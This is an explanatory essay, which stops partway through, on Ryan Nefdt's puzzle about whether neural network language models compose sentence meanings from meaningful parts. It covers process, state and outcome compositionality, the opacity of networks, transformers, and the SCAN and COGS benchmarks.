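# Ryan Nefdt's Puzzle about Compositionality in Machines

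## What compositionality requires, and three ways a system can have it

In *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines* (2020), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, the philosopher Ryan Nefdt asked whether artificial neural networks used for language arrive at the meaning of a sentence through the meanings of its parts. Linguists and philosophers call this compositionality, and many of them hold that human languages are compositional, at least for the most part. Nefdt concluded that nobody could tell whether neural networks work this way, because an investigator would first have to know which parts of a sentence contribute significantly to the network's computation, and the networks were too opaque for that.

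Much of the article is about what "compositional" should mean, because Nefdt thinks the debate about machines had used the word for several different properties without distinguishing them.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. The first layer takes in numbers that stand for the input, such as the words of a sentence. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Its output goes to the following layer, and this continues until the last layer, which produces the network's output. The layers between the first and last are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is a deep neural network.

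The weights come from training rather than being set by hand. The network produces an output for an example, and a program measures the error against the correct answer. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, a step called backpropagation, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. After training, the weights stay fixed and computation runs only forwards, from input to output.

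A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given "the kitten sleeps", it gives a probability for each token that might come next. In *Large Language Models*, Mitchell (2024) defines a large language model as typically a deep neural network with a great many weights that computes such probabilities. Nefdt mainly had recurrent networks in mind, which read a sentence one word at a time and take their own previous state as a further input at each step. Training a network to predict the next word requires no information about grammar or meaning beyond what the text carries, so it is an open question what sort of procedure the training produces.

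### The principle and the argument from productivity

In its intuitive version, the principle of compositionality is that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way the parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. "Determine" is vague, and semanticists usually interpret it in terms of a function, so Nefdt also gives a functional version, in which the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its immediate constituents and of the syntactic rule that joins them. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit in the grammar of the sentence, and an expression's immediate constituents are the ones you get when you first divide it.

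The logician Richard Montague put this into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets out in general form. Write m(x) for the meaning of x, and suppose that a syntactic rule F joins two expressions a and b. The language is compositional with respect to F if there is an operation G on meanings such that

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

whenever F applies. Every syntactic rule needs a partner G of this kind.

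In *Compositionality*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Nefdt and Potts (2024) work through the sentence "the kitten sleeps quietly". The sentence first divides into a noun phrase, "the kitten", and a verb phrase, "sleeps quietly". One function takes the meanings of "the" and "kitten" and returns a meaning α for the noun phrase. Another takes the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" and returns a meaning β for the verb phrase. A third takes α and β and returns the meaning of the sentence. On a simple textbook treatment, α would be a particular animal, β would be the set of things that sleep quietly, and the sentence would be true if the animal belonged to the set.

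The last step has access only to α and β, not to anything below them in the structure. So if "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning, no later operation on that meaning can depend on whether the kitten or the treat was the grammatical subject.

The functional version allows different sentences to share a meaning, just as the square root of 4 and the cube root of 8 are both 2. (Nefdt calls the function surjective, but what matters here is that it can be many-to-one.) It does not allow the same parts, combined by the same rule, to have two meanings. "Every boy loves some girl" seems to violate this, since it can mean that each boy loves some girl or other, or that there is one girl whom every boy loves. Semanticists have several answers, most of which let the parts combine in two different ways or in a different order, so that each reading has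 its own derivation.

The usual evidence for the principle is productivity, the ability to understand an apparently unlimited number of new sentences. The argument goes back at least to Gottlob Frege. Competent speakers normally understand a new sentence without further information, so something they already know must determine its meaning. The only plausible candidate is their knowledge of its words and structure.

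This is an inference to the best explanation, so it cannot rule out exceptions, and there are many. The linguist Ray Jackendoff put the number of English idioms at around twenty-five thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the argument is reasonably strong for the modest claim that natural languages are by and large compositional, but productivity does not support the stricter requirement that immediate constituents suffice. Nefdt's functional version includes that requirement. In the course handout *Compositionality*, Potts (2025) says that neither productivity nor systematicity (the fact that someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John") strictly implies the principle, and that weaker principles might explain both.

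### Which parts are meaningful

On any version of the principle, expressions have parts that carry meaning. Nefdt tries to say which parts those are.

The formal theory of parts and wholes does not determine which parts of a sentence are its natural units. On the definition Nefdt uses, nothing is a part of itself, no two things are parts of each other, and a part of a part is a part of the whole. We can divide "A man walked into the room" into "a man", "walked" and "into the room", or we can group "man walked" together and leave "a" on its own. Both divisions satisfy all three conditions, but "man walked" is not a natural unit of the sentence. A speaker can move "into the room" to the front ("Into the room, a man walked"), while no comparable operation picks out "man walked".

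Syntax is a better criterion, but it includes too much. English sentences must have a subject, so speakers say "It is raining" although there is no thing that rains. "It" is a syntactic unit but, on Nefdt's view, contributes nothing to the meaning. Some linguists would dispute the example, because the theory of direct compositionality, which Nefdt attributes to Pauline Jacobson, gives every syntactic constituent a meaning, including this "it".

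Nefdt defines a meaningful part as an item that satisfies the three conditions on parthood and also plays a significant role in the meaning of the whole. It may be a word, a morpheme such as the "de" in "decomposition", or a partly fixed construction of the kind found in idioms. Nefdt leaves open what meaning is and takes an instrumental approach, asking which parts are useful for calculating the meaning of the whole expression.

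There is no threshold for "significant", which is a weakness, though perhaps a tolerable one. More importantly, usefulness is relative to a calculation, and different calculations can use different parts. Nefdt and Potts illustrate this with the kitten sentence, where one analysis takes "sleeps" as an atom and another splits it into "sleep" and present tense. Similarly, "a lot of" can count as three words or as one unit. The principle of compositionality is compatible with all of these analyses. Two compositional systems could therefore understand the same sentence through different parts, and a grammar book would not show which parts either system used.

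Nefdt states two principles on this basis. The Meaningful Parts Principle (MPP) is that if the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole, there must be meaningful parts. The Knowable Parts Principle (KPP) is that knowing the meaning of a whole expression requires the ability to identify its meaningful parts. Identifying the parts requires less than knowing what they mean. For example, readers of Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" can pick out the parts that ought to carry meaning, even if they have no idea what the whole sentence could mean.

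Nefdt regards both principles as relatively uncontroversial. That is fair for the MPP, which comes close to restating the principle of compositionality. The KPP is a much stronger claim, about knowledge. Nefdt writes that "we" must identify the parts, and "we" could be the speaker who works out the meaning or a researcher who studies the speaker from outside.

### Process, state and outcome

A system has process compositionality if it computes the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. It has state compositionality if the result can be divided into meaningful parts, however the system produced it. Nefdt compares this to a finished jigsaw puzzle, which can be separated into pieces whether the puzzler began with the corners or sorted by colour. Outcome compositionality requires only that the system's outputs look compositional, whatever happens inside it.

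Potts gives an English example of each. Speakers very likely compose phrases like "every linguist" from the two words, so these are process compositional. "A lot of" is state compositional because a semanticist could devise a compositional analysis of it, though the analysis might well seem contrived. "Better late than never" may be only outcome compositional for people who have memorised it and use it as a block.

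Similar outputs can also come from systems that follow different rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes an example from W. V. Quine in which half of a group of Danish schoolboys learn English from an old-fashioned Latinate grammar and half from a modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit what every boy says, but each set guides only the boys who learned it.

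### A language of one hundred sentences

Nefdt borrows a case from the philosopher Gareth Evans, devised in 1981, that separates the kinds more sharply. A small language has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its hundred sentences combines one name with one predicate. One speaker has memorised every sentence with its meaning. Another knows the ten names, the ten predicates and one rule for combining a name with a predicate, twenty-one items in all. The two speakers give the same answers about every sentence.

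If an eleventh name is added, the speaker with the rule understands ten new sentences as soon as they learn whom it refers to, while the speaker with the list must learn the ten one by one, because the list contains only whole sentences. Williams (2012) observes in *Davidson on reference* that forgetting differs in the same way. Someone who forgets what a name refers to no longer understands any of the ten sentences that contain it, whereas sentences learned separately would show no such pattern.

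| | Speaker with the list | Speaker with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Items in memory | 100 | 21 |
| New items for an eleventh name | 10 | 1 |
| Sentences lost with one name | no such pattern | 10 |
| Process compositionality | no | yes |
| State compositionality | yes | yes |
| Outcome compositionality | for the first 100 sentences | for all 110 |

The list has state compositionality because every sentence on it divides into a name and a predicate, even though the speaker never uses the division. Whether the speaker with the list has outcome compositionality depends on the test. The speaker passes a test limited to the original hundred sentences but fails one that includes the eleventh name.

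Patterns of learning and loss are good evidence about the process, but they can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate that followed Evans, describes a counterexample by the philosopher Martin Davies. In it, the speaker with the list stores the hundred entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If the supply fails in certain places, the speaker loses all the sentences with a given name together, as if they had forgotten the name, even though they have only a list.

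Davies thought the problem was that the plumbing is insensitive to the information in the cells, so he proposed also looking at revision, meaning which sentences change when a speaker changes their mind about one expression. Revision also helps with another rival, a third speaker who has no separate rule, only ten names, and ten predicates that each carry their own instructions for combining with a name. This speaker would lose and gain words in the same pattern as the speaker with the rule, but Davies held that patterns of revision could tell them apart. The blog post doubts that revision is safe from a cleverer version of the nutrient story, and it is hard to see what would guarantee that it is, since each new pattern rules out only some mechanisms.

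### Which kind entails which

State compositionality does not entail process compositionality. The speaker with the list already shows this, and Nefdt adds an example adapted from Zoltán Szabó. A child, Arthur, has learned "It is raining" and "This is an apple", and knows that "Rain is falling" fits the same circumstances as "It is raining". But he doesn't understand "This apple is falling". He learned the meaning of "Rain is falling" as a whole, by association, instead of building it from "rain" and "falling", even though the sentence has those parts and a more experienced speaker would use them. The example stipulates that Arthur learned by association; in a real child, failure to understand one new sentence would be only a sign of this.

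Arthur is also a problem for the KPP. He knows what "Rain is falling" means without relying on identifying its parts, though Nefdt allows that he could recognise that it has some. The KPP can therefore hold at most for those who reach a meaning by composing it. This restriction fits Nefdt's remark that the principle is a specific requirement of process compositionality, but the principle's wording suggests a broader scope.

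In the other direction, Nefdt accepts that a compositional process usually leads to a state that one can take apart, but argues there are exceptions. For example, a second-language speaker describing a maths problem they worked on in a classroom says that, after finding x, they "went back to the drawing board" to find y. The speaker combines the words literally and means a physical board. English listeners take the phrase as the idiom for starting over, a meaning that does not divide into the meanings of "drawing" and "board".

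The example is less convincing than it looks because it involves two meanings. The speaker composed a meaning that divides into the meanings of the words, and the speaker's process did not produce the listeners' meaning, which does not divide this way. Nefdt's other linguistic case, a Russian sentence from Roman Jakobson, has a similar problem. The words for "mother" and "daughter" have the same form as subject and as object, yet the sentence can only be read as saying that the mother loves the daughter. Nefdt concedes that this reading divides into the meanings of its parts in the ordinary way. It would be safer to say that process compositionality entails state compositionality for the meaning that the process computes.

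Nefdt maintains that outcome compositionality does not entail process compositionality. A translation program could turn "John kicked the bucket yesterday" into "John died yesterday" by replacing one string with another. The output would be a compositional sentence even though the program composed no meanings to produce it.

Nefdt wavers in the 2020 text on whether outcome compositionality entails state compositionality. He first says that the translation program's outcome compositionality would entail state compositionality, because outcome compositionality is "a special case of state compositionality", the local one. In the next paragraph he concludes that the entailment fails, because single segments of an output can be compositional when the whole is not. The two statements are compatible if the first is about a segment and the second is about the complete output. But Nefdt also says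 that outcome compositionality does not need meaningful parts, which state compositionality requires by definition, so outcome compositionality can hardly be a special case of it.

Nefdt and Potts define the terms more clearly. Process compositionality means that people actually perform computations corresponding to a compositional analysis. State compositionality means that such an analysis is possible in principle, whether or not anyone carries it out. Outcome compositionality means that the input and output appear compositional. Under these definitions, process compositionality does entail state compositionality, because a computation that composes the meaning shows that a compositional analysis exists. State and outcome compositionality are still hard to tell apart. Nefdt and Potts use "Better late than never" as their example of outcome compositionality, but they also accept that the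 phrase can be given a compositional analysis, which is all that state compositionality requires.

"Possible in principle" may also be too easy a condition to meet. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that one can recode any assignment of meanings to expressions as a compositional one by replacing the original meanings with more abstract objects from which they can be recovered. Without some limit on what counts as a meaning, even "kick the bucket" would be state compositional. Nefdt and Potts discuss this result in connection with the principle of compositionality in general, and answer that the mere existence of a compositional treatment is no reason to adopt it. The 2020 definition partly guards against the problem by requiring that the parts be meaningful.

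The three kinds also differ in what an investigator has to know. For Nefdt, process compositionality requires the MPP and the KPP in full, so the investigator must find the parts the system actually used. State compositionality requires the MPP and a weakened KPP, for which any meaningful parts will do. Outcome compositionality requires neither, and an investigator can look for it in the outputs alone.

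## Nefdt's argument that opacity blocks a verdict on neural networks

Nefdt thinks that most of the machine learning research available in 2020 had only tracked outcome compositionality. He argues that nobody could say whether neural networks had either of the other two kinds, because nobody knew which parts of a sentence the networks relied on. He does not number the steps of the argument, but they are roughly these:

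1. If a system gets the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, there must be meaningful parts (the MPP).
2. To show that a system has process compositionality, an investigator must identify the parts it used. To show state compositionality, the investigator must identify some meaningful parts, though not necessarily those.
3. In a deep neural network, nobody knows which parts of the input, or of the states in later layers, the system treats as meaningful.
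4. The network's behaviour can show only outcome compositionality, which entails neither of the other kinds.
5. So nobody can tell whether the network has process or state compositionality.

The argument depends most on step 3. A network that processes "the kitten sleeps quietly" might respond to the four words, to "sleeps quietly" as a frequent pair, or to some statistical feature that matches no unit of grammar. The second hidden layer receives only the numbers that the first one produced, so an investigator who does not know what mattered in the sentence will not know what matters in those numbers either. On Nefdt's account, the network's designers know its architecture and the functions that its units apply, because they chose them, but they don't know which pieces of information play a significant role once the network is running.

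In step 4, Nefdt criticizes how researchers had tested networks. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, for example, concluded from a network's failures on new commands that it had not learned compositional rules. Nefdt objects that they inferred something about the process from the outcome.

### Epistemic opacity and meaningful parts

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computations whose relevant steps people do not know or cannot check. Nefdt thinks this definition is too broad. Some proofs in infinitary logic would count as opaque, and so would a simple Python program shown to Nefdt's grandmother. Humphreys also mentions simulations in which large-scale patterns emerge only when the program runs, but people can often explain such patterns afterwards. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents with only a mild preference about their neighbours sort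 themselves into separate areas, and the preference explains the result.

Humphreys has a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements of a process. Nefdt doubts that we know the limits of our own nature well enough to apply this notion. Relativity, for example, might have seemed essentially opaque to a Newtonian.

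Julian Newman argued instead that large simulations often seem opaque because of bad software engineering. Programmers who divide a program into modules can find errors one module at a time. Nefdt finds this persuasive for climate models, which combine many pieces of code written by people. This argument is much harder to apply to a neural network, because its procedure comes from training and no programmer divided it into modules.

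For step 3, Nefdt relies on Emily Sullivan, who wrote that modellers cannot predict which data points will be most salient to a network. Sullivan drew a milder conclusion from this than Nefdt does. On her account, the main limit on our understanding is uncertainty about the link between a model and the phenomenon it models, and the model's inner details matter less. That may be right for a network that predicts disease, where the aim is to understand the disease. But her account doesn't help with compositionality, because there we want to understand the network's inner process.

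Nefdt thinks the puzzle is special to language because compositionality requires meaningful parts and other tasks may not. When a network recognises a face, there is no obvious question about which parts of the image carry meaning. But in a footnote he weakens this contrast by reporting Zoltán Szabó's observation that people also interpret new scenes, apparently from smaller interpretable parts. The argument from productivity might therefore apply to vision too. The puzzle would then arise wherever there is a case for compositionality, and language would be only the clearest example.

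### Two different conclusions

Nefdt states the result in two ways. He sometimes says that networks for natural language respect neither the MPP nor the KPP and "do not decompose homogeneously into separable units". Elsewhere he says that they may turn out to use compositional rules, but that their opacity may make this claim impossible to evaluate.

These conclusions are incompatible if failing to respect the MPP means having no meaningful parts. A network without meaningful parts is not compositional, and anyone who knew that it had none would already have a verdict. (Strictly speaking, a network cannot violate the MPP at all, since the principle only says what must be true if the meaning of the whole depends on the parts.)

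The premises support only the second conclusion. Step 3 is about ignorance, and not knowing which parts are meaningful is no reason to think that none are. Someone looking at an unfamiliar script may be unable to tell where words begin and end, but the text still has words. "Potentially impossible" is also too strong. Elsewhere Nefdt ties the conclusion to the current understanding of networks, and the premises support only that weaker claim.

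The argument is weaker for state compositionality than for process compositionality, because step 2 then requires only some meaningful parts. If the question is about a sentence that the network produces, a linguist can divide it using an ordinary grammar, without knowing anything about the network. Nefdt seems to mean the network's internal state, since he imagines stopping a computation halfway to look at it, and opacity does matter there. But the later definition by Nefdt and Potts requires only that a compositional analysis be possible, not that anyone has found one.

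Some people may have confused the two conclusions when citing the paper. Gamallo (2023), in *Contextualized Word Senses*, lists it among works suggesting that large neural models capture composite meaning without learning explicit rules of combination. Nefdt's argument does not support this, because a network whose rules nobody can identify may still have learned such rules.

There has been little other direct discussion, and no detailed reply seems to exist. The online archive PhilArchive lists seven citations. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) cites a 2020 work by Nefdt, probably this one, but only for the point that people often wrongly attribute the principle of compositionality to Frege. The three objections below are new, though they rely on familiar points.

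### Who has to identify the parts?

The KPP is most plausible for someone working out what an expression means. Step 2 is about an investigator, who usually knows what the sentence means and wants to know how the network processed it. The KPP does not specify what the investigator needs to know.

If we apply the KPP to the network instead, the network's computation has to distinguish the parts, and it could do that even if the investigator did not know which parts they were. In Evans's language of one hundred sentences, the speaker who has the rule composes meanings whether or not anyone else has discovered this.

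The best reply is to give up the KPP and rely on the evidential principle that we can't show that a system computes meanings from parts without knowing which parts it uses. Nefdt comes close to this when he says that the question about machines depends partly on whether we can identify the parts they treat as meaningful.

We can reasonably expect this of a complete explanation, but not of all evidence. A speaker who learns an eleventh name and immediately understands ten new sentences has probably learned a rule, and we can say so before finding out how the speaker stores names. Linguists can disagree about whether "sleeps" is one meaningful part or two without doubting that people build "sleeps quietly" from smaller meanings. Step 2 should therefore require only evidence that a system builds meanings from parts, and that evidence may fall well short of a list of the parts.

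### Training and the finished network

Nefdt relies heavily on back-propagation in step 3. He says it is very hard to isolate any stable semantic value in a network that keeps reassigning its weights. He adds that even if we stopped a computation to look at its state, back-propagation would leave us without a clear path to the final state.

But back-propagation is part of training, and the weights of a finished network no longer change. An investigator can record every number the network computes for a sentence, change one of them and run the sentence again. Some systems continue to learn while in use, but an investigator can save a copy and study it. Nefdt concedes in a footnote that updating need not prevent transparency. His example is dynamic semantics, a family of theories that treat the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to the context. The meaningful parts are still easy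 to identify in these theories.

The best reply is that someone can have all the numbers without knowing what they do. This is clear in transformers, the design behind current language models, though Nefdt's paper does not discuss them. A transformer keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each token, whereas a recurrent network carries a running state from one word to the next. Each token starts with a token embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, together with information about its position. Each layer then revises these vectors in a step called self-attention.

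Gamallo explains self-attention with the sentence "Give me love not money". The network multiplies each word's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives the word three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To revise the vector for "love", it takes the dot product of the query for "love" with the key for each of the five words. It turns the five results into positive weights that add up to one, and then uses these to take a weighted sum of the values. Leaving out a scaling factor, the new vector for word i is

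Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

Each layer does this many times in parallel, with different matrices, in units called attention heads. BERT-large, a transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, computes 1,178 vectors for each word by Gamallo's count, or 5,890 for the five words. An investigator can print out all of them, but Gamallo complains that there are no clear linguistic clues to what each one encodes. This is enough to support step 3 without appealing to back-propagation.

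The input to a transformer is a little less opaque than Nefdt's argument suggests. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, finds that token embeddings carry a good deal of information about meaning. In a version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". This is some evidence that the network treats individual words as meaningful, although similar vectors alone do not show how the network uses them. The neighbours of "rock" include both "stone" and "punk", so a single vector covers the geological and the musical sense until the context separates them.

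Grindrod also notes that a transformer has no obvious vector for the meaning of a sentence. The final vectors for "Birds" and "fly" together are one candidate for the meaning of "Birds fly", but they contain more than that meaning, because they differ if the previous sentence was "London is the capital of England". An investigator who wants to show that the network computes the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts may therefore have to find the sentence's meaning in the network as well as the meanings of the parts.

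### Brains are opaque too

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proponents of compositionality treat people's understanding of new sentences as evidence for it, even though nobody can point to the meaning of "kitten" in a brain. If the inference works for people despite this, it is not obvious why it should fail for a neural network.

Nefdt could reply that the argument from productivity does not establish process compositionality for people either. The argument is about what determines the meanings of sentences, and people might compute those meanings in some other way. Nefdt allows in passing that humans may use non-compositional rules, and Nefdt and Potts call the relation between compositionality and human language processing an open question. This reply would be consistent, but Nefdt would have to give up the idea that machines pose a special problem.

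A better reply is that the same performance is weaker evidence of composition in a model than in a person, because it is harder to rule out that the model used memorised fragments or superficial cues. An inference to the best explanation depends on what else could explain the behaviour. People do not have the memory or the experience to have learned most sentences one by one, but language models have much more of both. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, give the example of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from two trillion tokens of text. They also warn that test questions may already be in a model's training data.

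Outcome compositionality does not entail process compositionality, so step 4 is correct. But step 5 follows only if behaviour is no evidence about the process, and it is. If a network passed a test that it could not pass using only memory and superficial cues, we would learn something about its process.

Evidence from inside a brain or a network can also be hard to interpret. Nefdt discusses an example from Jeffry Pelletier in which one group of neurons is active during one task and a second group during another. When someone performs a task that combines the two, an entirely new group might become active instead. The activity for the whole could still be a function of the activity for the parts. Nefdt counts this as state compositionality, and says that process compositionality involves recombining the actual materials found in the parts.

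Transformers might not meet that condition. As Grindrod points out, self-attention almost never leaves a word's vector unchanged, so the materials rarely survive in their original form. But a system that computes the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts satisfies Nefdt's main definition of process compositionality even if it alters the parts along the way, and that definition seems the better one to use.

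### Nefdt's later views

In *Are machines radically contextualist?*, Nefdt (2023) argued that meaning in machines is best interpreted as radically contextualist at the metasemantic level, which concerns what gives expressions their meanings. Contextualists hold that what someone says with a sentence generally depends on context. For example, "The leaves are green", said of brown leaves that someone has painted green, may be true on one occasion and false on another. On a common definition, which Grindrod adopts from François Recanati, radical contextualists add that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what someone says, so context must always contribute.

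If machines are radically contextualist in this sense, it would be a mistake to look inside them for one fixed meaning that each word brings to every sentence. They could still be compositional, because the meaning of a sentence in a context could depend on what its words mean in that context, even if none of them means the same thing elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the standing meaning of an expression from its meaning on an occasion, and gives a version of the principle of compositionality for each.

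Grindrod, who does not discuss Nefdt's proposal, argues that transformers are contextualist but not radically so. The token embedding works as a standing meaning, and it is a vector of the same type as those that self-attention produces in context. The conclusion depends on Grindrod's explicit assumption that language models interpret the sentences they receive.

In 2021, Nefdt and Potts wrote that large language models seem, at least in some instances, "to arrive at process compositional analyses", and that this may explain how they generalise to new expressions. This is the clearest change from the 2020 paper, in which Nefdt had said that such a claim might be impossible to evaluate.

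This reverses the practical verdict, at least tentatively and for some cases. The original argument could still have been right in 2020, with step 3 becoming false later as researchers learned more about networks. But the encyclopedia entry does not specify which instances it means or which parts the models use. Its suggestion that compositional processing may explain generalisation also resembles the argument from productivity, applied to machines rather than people. If Nefdt now accepts that kind of argument for machines, he has relaxed step 4 as well.

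Ladyman and Nefdt are more cautious. They write that language models are still largely considered black boxes, despite notable progress on interpretability. *Break It Down* (Lepori et al., 2023), which they cite as evidence on compositionality, suggests that networks often divide a task into subroutines and carry these out in separate subnetworks. A subroutine need not correspond to a meaningful part of a sentence, so this does not directly answer Nefdt's 2020 question. Ladyman and Nefdt also think that language models probably reach their results by different mechanisms than people do. That would not rule out process compositionality, because two systems can compose the meaning of the same sentence from different parts.

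## Systematicity and what tests of behaviour can show

On Nefdt's account, behaviour can establish only outcome compositionality. Most tests of neural networks are inspired by an older argument that gives behaviour a larger role. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that what people can understand shows that their thoughts have parts, and that neural networks were therefore poor models of the mind.

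### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Their main evidence was systematicity, the observation that a mind that can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They explained it by supposing that thoughts consist of symbols, much as sentences consist of words, and that mental operations respond to how the symbols are arranged. The two sentences have the same constituents, and each word means about the same in both, so a mind that can build one thought can build the other. A neural network need not have constituents. Training might produce a network that handles the first sentence but fails on the second, and if a network did handle both, nothing in its basic design would explain why.

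The argument from productivity supports the same conclusion, but it assumes that people could in principle understand unlimited numbers of sentences, which a critic can deny. The argument from systematicity assumes only that nobody's understanding consists of isolated sentences. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that this weaker assumption makes it the stronger argument.

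Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic by implementing a classical symbol system. But they thought the symbols would then provide the whole psychological explanation, and the network would explain only how the hardware carries them out. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) present this as a dilemma in *From Frege to ChatGPT*: either networks fail to reproduce systematic behaviour, or they reproduce it by merely implementing a classical system.

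David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument for the first horn proves too much. It relies on basic features of neural networks, which a network that implements a classical system also has. If those features ruled out systematicity, they would rule it out in that network too, a conclusion Fodor and Pylyshyn did not accept.

The dilemma is about what networks can do and explain, whereas Nefdt's puzzle is about what we can know about them. The puzzle could remain even if a network passed every test of systematicity. But if the dilemma's second horn were right, the puzzle would be much easier, because systematic behaviour would be enough to show that a network had structured representations, even if nobody could say what the parts were. Nefdt's claim that outcome compositionality does not entail process compositionality is therefore also an objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Russin and colleagues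 similarly object that a successful network could be implementing a classical system, but that nothing guarantees it.

### Is systematicity a sign of compositionality?

Nefdt has three further doubts about systematicity, each of which he takes from other work.

Kent Johnson argued that systematicity is not a general feature of language. Exceptions are easy to find in English, where we can say "the child is asleep" and "the sleeping child", but not "the asleep child". Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for some irregularity, such as idioms and words whose meaning shifts with context, so a few exceptions do not refute them. But exceptions do make it harder to say which related sentences a system ought to understand.

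Markus Werning gave a formal argument that systematicity is not a clear indicator of compositionality. For example, Evans's speaker with the list has a perfectly systematic understanding of the hundred sentences that involves no composition.

Reinhard Blutner and colleagues argued that compositionality is not sufficient for systematicity either. Robert Hadley made a related point against Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1997, observing that even a classical symbol system could be programmed to have gaps in what it can interpret. For example, a program might compose meanings using a rule that accepts "Mary" only as an object. It would interpret "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

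These are all arguments against the claim that systematicity entails compositionality. Systematicity could still be good evidence of compositionality, depending on how well a particular test rules out the alternatives.

### SCAN

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in 2018. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. SCAN consists of all 20,910 commands that a small grammar generates from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, a network given "jump opposite left and walk thrice" should produce LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting and "thrice" means acting three times.

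Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways:

- **Random split.** The networks scored nearly 100%.
- **Length split.** The test commands required longer action sequences than any in training. Many standard networks have trouble with this kind of test, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*
- **Held-out verb.** Training included "jump" on its own, but no longer command that contained it. The networks saw "walk twice" and "look twice" and had to work out "jump twice". Accuracy was about 1.2%.

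The random split was a weak test because, even when training used only 2% of the available commands, each test command without a conjunction appeared in the training set eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split requires only what Hadley called weak systematicity, the ability to handle familiar words in new combinations, but only in grammatical positions they occupied in training. The test with the held-out verb comes closer to requiring strong systematicity, the ability to handle words in positions where they never appeared in training.

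Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked systematic compositional skills, but Nefdt rejects this inference from outcome to process. Failure on "jump twice" is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that the network had no single rule for "twice" that covered every verb. It is weaker evidence that the network composed nothing, since the network might have combined "walk" and "twice" by a rule that covered only the verbs it had seen with modifiers.

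Success is no easier to interpret than failure. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks could produce good scores on SCAN without structured representations. In other cases, a successful network's design gives some information about how it works. Russin and others built a recurrent network in which one stream of processing determined where in the command to attend, and another translated the attended word into an action. It scored 78.4% on the held-out verb. A network based on a similar principle, with a few changes such as added noise, reached 98.8%. Because the second stream translates individual words, these networks probably did not treat whole commands as units.

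Nefdt also complains in a footnote that some researchers confuse semantic compositionality with the ability to combine strings, and that they test for it on nonsense words or ungrammatical strings. The principle of compositionality is about meaning, so such experiments might not test it at all.

The footnote doesn't name SCAN, and the complaint only partly applies to it. SCAN's words are ordinary English, and its commands correspond to actions. On Nefdt's own instrumental approach to meaning, it is hard to see why an action sequence could not serve as the meaning of a command, though one could object that the networks never jump or walk and merely convert one string into another. Nonsense words can also have meaning if the experiment assigns them something to stand for.

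### COGS and the effect of format

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, is closer to ordinary semantics. The network receives an English sentence and has to produce a logical form, a formula that shows who did what to whom. Some test sentences put familiar words in new roles, so that a noun seen only as a subject becomes an object. Others have new structures. A network trained on "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" modifies the object, might have to interpret "The cake on the table burned", where the modifier belongs to the subject. Others contain more layers of embedding than any sentence in training.

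Standard networks did poorly on the new structures, partly because of the format of the answers. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released a revised version, ReCOGS. They removed irrelevant symbols from the logical forms, separated the effect of longer sentences from that of deeper embedding, and weakened an accidental link between a word's position and the number of its variable. The meanings did not change, but the same models did much better on new structures.

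Vegner and colleagues conclude that neither success nor failure on COGS reveals much about a model's capacity for systematic representation. That seems a little too strong for the revised test, but it is a fair warning about the original, in which a network could have composed the right meaning and still lost marks for the form of its answer. This supports Nefdt's objection to inferring process from outcome better than any of his own examples, because the researchers changed only the required output, and the results then seemed to support a different conclusion about the process.

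### Learning to compose

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small artificial languages, rather than just one, so that it would learn how to pick up a new language from a few examples. Researchers call this meta-learning.

Each training episode had its own hidden grammar, with inputs drawn from eight nonsense words and outputs from six colours. Some words stood for a colour, and others were operations on the words around them. In one episode, "gazzer" tripled whatever came before it, so a word for red followed by "gazzer" gave red, red, red. The network received some worked examples and a new query, and had to produce the colours for the query. After 100,000 training episodes the weights stayed fixed, so in a new episode the network could learn only from the examples in its input.

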